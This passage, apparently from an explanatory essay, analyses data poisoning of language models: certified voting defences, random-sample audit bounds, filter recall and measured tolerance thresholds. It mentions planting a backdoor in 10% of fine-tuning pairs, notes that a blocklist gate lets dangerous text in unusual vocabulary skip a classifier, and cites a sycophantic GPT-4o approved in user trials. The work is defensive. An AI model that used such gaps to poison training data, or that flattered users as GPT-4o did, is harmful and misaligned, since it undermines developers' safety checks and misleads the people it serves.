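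*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n bad examples in a training set of N. For a behaviour that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, a defence would tolerate at most around 50 bad examples in a training set of 50,000, or 0.1%.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models. Their best result is for choosing which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different tool. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.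 Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. Training only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Free text is harder to certify because every word affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on HH-RLHF with 20 shards each, so k could be at most nine. The basic method certified that the first token of the reply would stay the same for 86–95% of prompts with k = 1 and 10–46% with k = 9. A refined voting rule raised the k = 9 range to 42–62%, but the certified part of the reply was still only about one token long on average. If they used all 160,800 training pairs, nine pairs are 0.006% of the data, whereas Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels are wrong, which would be at least 16,000 pairs.

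Voting may help in practice well beyond what it can certify. When the team planted a backdoor in 10% of the pairs, voting cut the backdoor's success rate in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. But each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so shorter training may explain part of the drop. Voting is also less promising against harm that every shard contains, because all the models could learn the same bad behaviour and vote for it.

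The certificates cover only fine-tuning data, and extending them to pre-training would require training hundreds of models from scratch. They also don't show that the output would have been safe without the bad examples, which matters because harmless data can weaken refusal too.

### What an audit can establish

Instead of assuming a contamination rate, a developer can estimate it by having people check a random sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful examples in n draws is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit

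p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean draws, the limit is 0.0998%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates with the same formula that 2,995 draws are enough to get below 0.1%. A clean audit of 3,000 examples from a dataset of a million is therefore compatible with almost 1,000 harmful ones in the dataset. Doctors use the same "rule of three" for complications that haven't yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

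If the damage depends on a nearly constant number of bad examples, as it does for planted triggers, the audit has to grow with the dataset. Ruling out 250 harmful examples takes about 12,000 clean draws in a dataset of one million examples, and about 1.2 million in a dataset of 100 million.

The limit requires independent draws, an audit size fixed in advance and reviewers who recognise every harmful example they see. Drawing whole conversations at a time breaks the independence, because messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other. If reviewers catch only a fraction of harmful examples, the limit must be divided by that fraction. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% in the ToxicChat test. At that rate, finding no harm in 3,000 draws would give a limit of about 8,500 harmful examples in a million.

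A random sample also provides little information about rare inputs. If 0.1% of examples are dangerous requests, a sample of 3,000 contains about three. If all three replies are good, the upper limit on the local contamination rate is 63%, so most replies to dangerous requests could still be harmful. When examples are drawn at random from the dangerous requests alone, five good replies out of five lower the limit to 45%, and 299 out of 299 lower it to 1%.

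*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to focus an audit on the errors that matter most. It was tested on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, which help to determine conservation payments. Expert corrections lowered the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. An overall error rate could not have shown this, because mistaking cattle for a lion inflates the score far more than confusing two common species. The method predicts which corrections would change the score most, sends more of those records to experts, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. The auditor can stop at any time without invalidating the confidence interval. To estimate the mislabelling rate to within two percentage points, the method needed a median of 603 reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows early stopping. A safety auditor could use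 the attack success rate as the score, but would need to predict how each label affects it, and such predictions are still unreliable for language models.

### What a filter leaves behind

Developers usually filter data before training on it. A filter's recall r is the share of harmful examples that it removes. If it also removes a share f of the good ones, the harmful share of the remaining data is

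ε(1−r) / ( ε(1−r) + (1−ε)(1−f) )

The table applies this to a million examples, 5% of them harmful, and assumes the filter never removes a harmless one. The recall values in the first two rows come from tests on other data.

| Recall | Harmful examples left | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% (OpenAI's tool on ToxicChat) | 44,150 | 4.4% |
| 79% (Mendu and colleagues' web page classifier) | 10,500 | 1.1% |
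| 90% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 500 | 0.05% |

Getting down to 250 harmful examples would take a recall of 99.5%. The harmful share can rise if a filter removes a larger fraction of the good examples than of the bad ones. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this for one filter designed to select high-quality text. Such filters usually removed many openly harmful examples, but harmless-looking examples that weakened safety often scored as high as ordinary data.

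The harmful examples that a filter misses therefore tend to share whatever feature hid them, so they are not a random sample of the harmful ones. In the pipeline that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes, a document goes to a trained classifier only if it contains more than two terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pre-training documents skipped the classifier for this reason, so dangerous text in unusual vocabulary would pass however good the classifier was. Filtering changes Huber's Q as well as ε. If it removes every kind of harm except one, the overall rate may be very low while the local rate on that kind of input is as high as before.

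Auditing only the documents a filter flags can't show which harmful documents it missed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a safety classifier flagged 4.7% of documents as harmful. An audit of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. All the audited documents had scored above the classifier's threshold, so the audit measured only false alarms.

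Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no number of labels from flagged documents can give a useful bound on how many harmful documents the filter missed. They also proved that to rule out m misses among N₀ unflagged documents, an audit must check on the order of N₀/m of them. Even adaptive sampling can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. Recall can also be low when the missed documents are a small share of the whole dataset. If 1% of documents are harmful and the audit shows that missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the total, the filter may have missed half of the harmful documents.

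### A measured threshold

An audit limits how much bad data there is, but not how much the model can tolerate. A developer could measure tolerance in four steps:

1. Collect harmful examples that reviewers found in the real data, instead of writing new ones.
2. Add them to audited data at several rates, some well above the audit's upper limit, and train several models at each rate with the intended procedure.
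3. Test every model on harmful requests of many kinds and in many formats, including formats common in the training data.
4. Record the lowest rate at which the attack success rate could plausibly have risen by ten percentage points, allowing for differences between runs.

The result is an empirical version of the threshold breakdown point. If this point were 1% and the audit's upper limit were 0.1%, the developer could claim a tenfold margin for this model, procedure, data source and set of tests. Repeated runs are essential because otherwise identical runs can differ widely, as they did in Cao's study.

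A pilot run with a higher rate of harmful examples than the full dataset may provide no safety margin if their number matters more than their share. A pilot on 10,000 examples at 1% contains 100 harmful ones, while a full dataset of a million at 0.1% contains 1,000. If count matters more, the pilot needs to match the full dataset's count as well as its rate.

Even a carefully measured curve doesn't certify the worst case. For the simple estimates that Ke and Avella Medina analyse, such as the median, the worst replacements are known from theory, so it is enough to check what happens when the m lowest values become extremely high or the m highest become extremely low. Nobody knows the worst replacements for a language model, so a measured curve gives only an upper bound on the true threshold. The curve also can't rule out damage that appears only with an untested cue, and it applies to another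 model or a new source of data only by analogy.

### Assumptions that fail unnoticed

The argument for worst-case guarantees is that every alternative relies on an assumption about naturally occurring data, and that assumption can fail without warning. A new group of users may share a bias, or a supplier may change its filter. Testing may not reveal the change, because the test data may have the same fault. This happened when users in OpenAI's trial approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

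But a worst-case guarantee that gives no useful bound at realistic rates of harmful data doesn't protect against this either. Voting certifies robustness to up to nine changed pairs in a dataset that probably has thousands of wrong ones. The Byzantine bounds aren't useful either when nearly every client holds a few bad examples. A developer who insists on worst-case bounds will in practice train the model without any guarantee.

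Assumptions that an audit can check seem preferable. Experts can relabel a random sample from each group and test whether the local rate is below its limit, or whether most raters are wrong. They would have to repeat this whenever the data source changed, and they still couldn't check groups that nobody had thought to define.

For small, carefully collected datasets, an audit can also make a worst-case certificate usable. If 3,000 random draws from Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling data had all been clean, the developer could have been 95% confident that fewer than 50 of the 50,000 examples were bad. The certificate for the median test case covers 249 changes, so the developer could then say that bad examples hadn't affected the choice of tool in that case, without assuming anything about how they arose. A chat log of the same size in which 5% of the examples are bad would contain 2,500 bad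 examples, ten times as many as 500 shards could tolerate.
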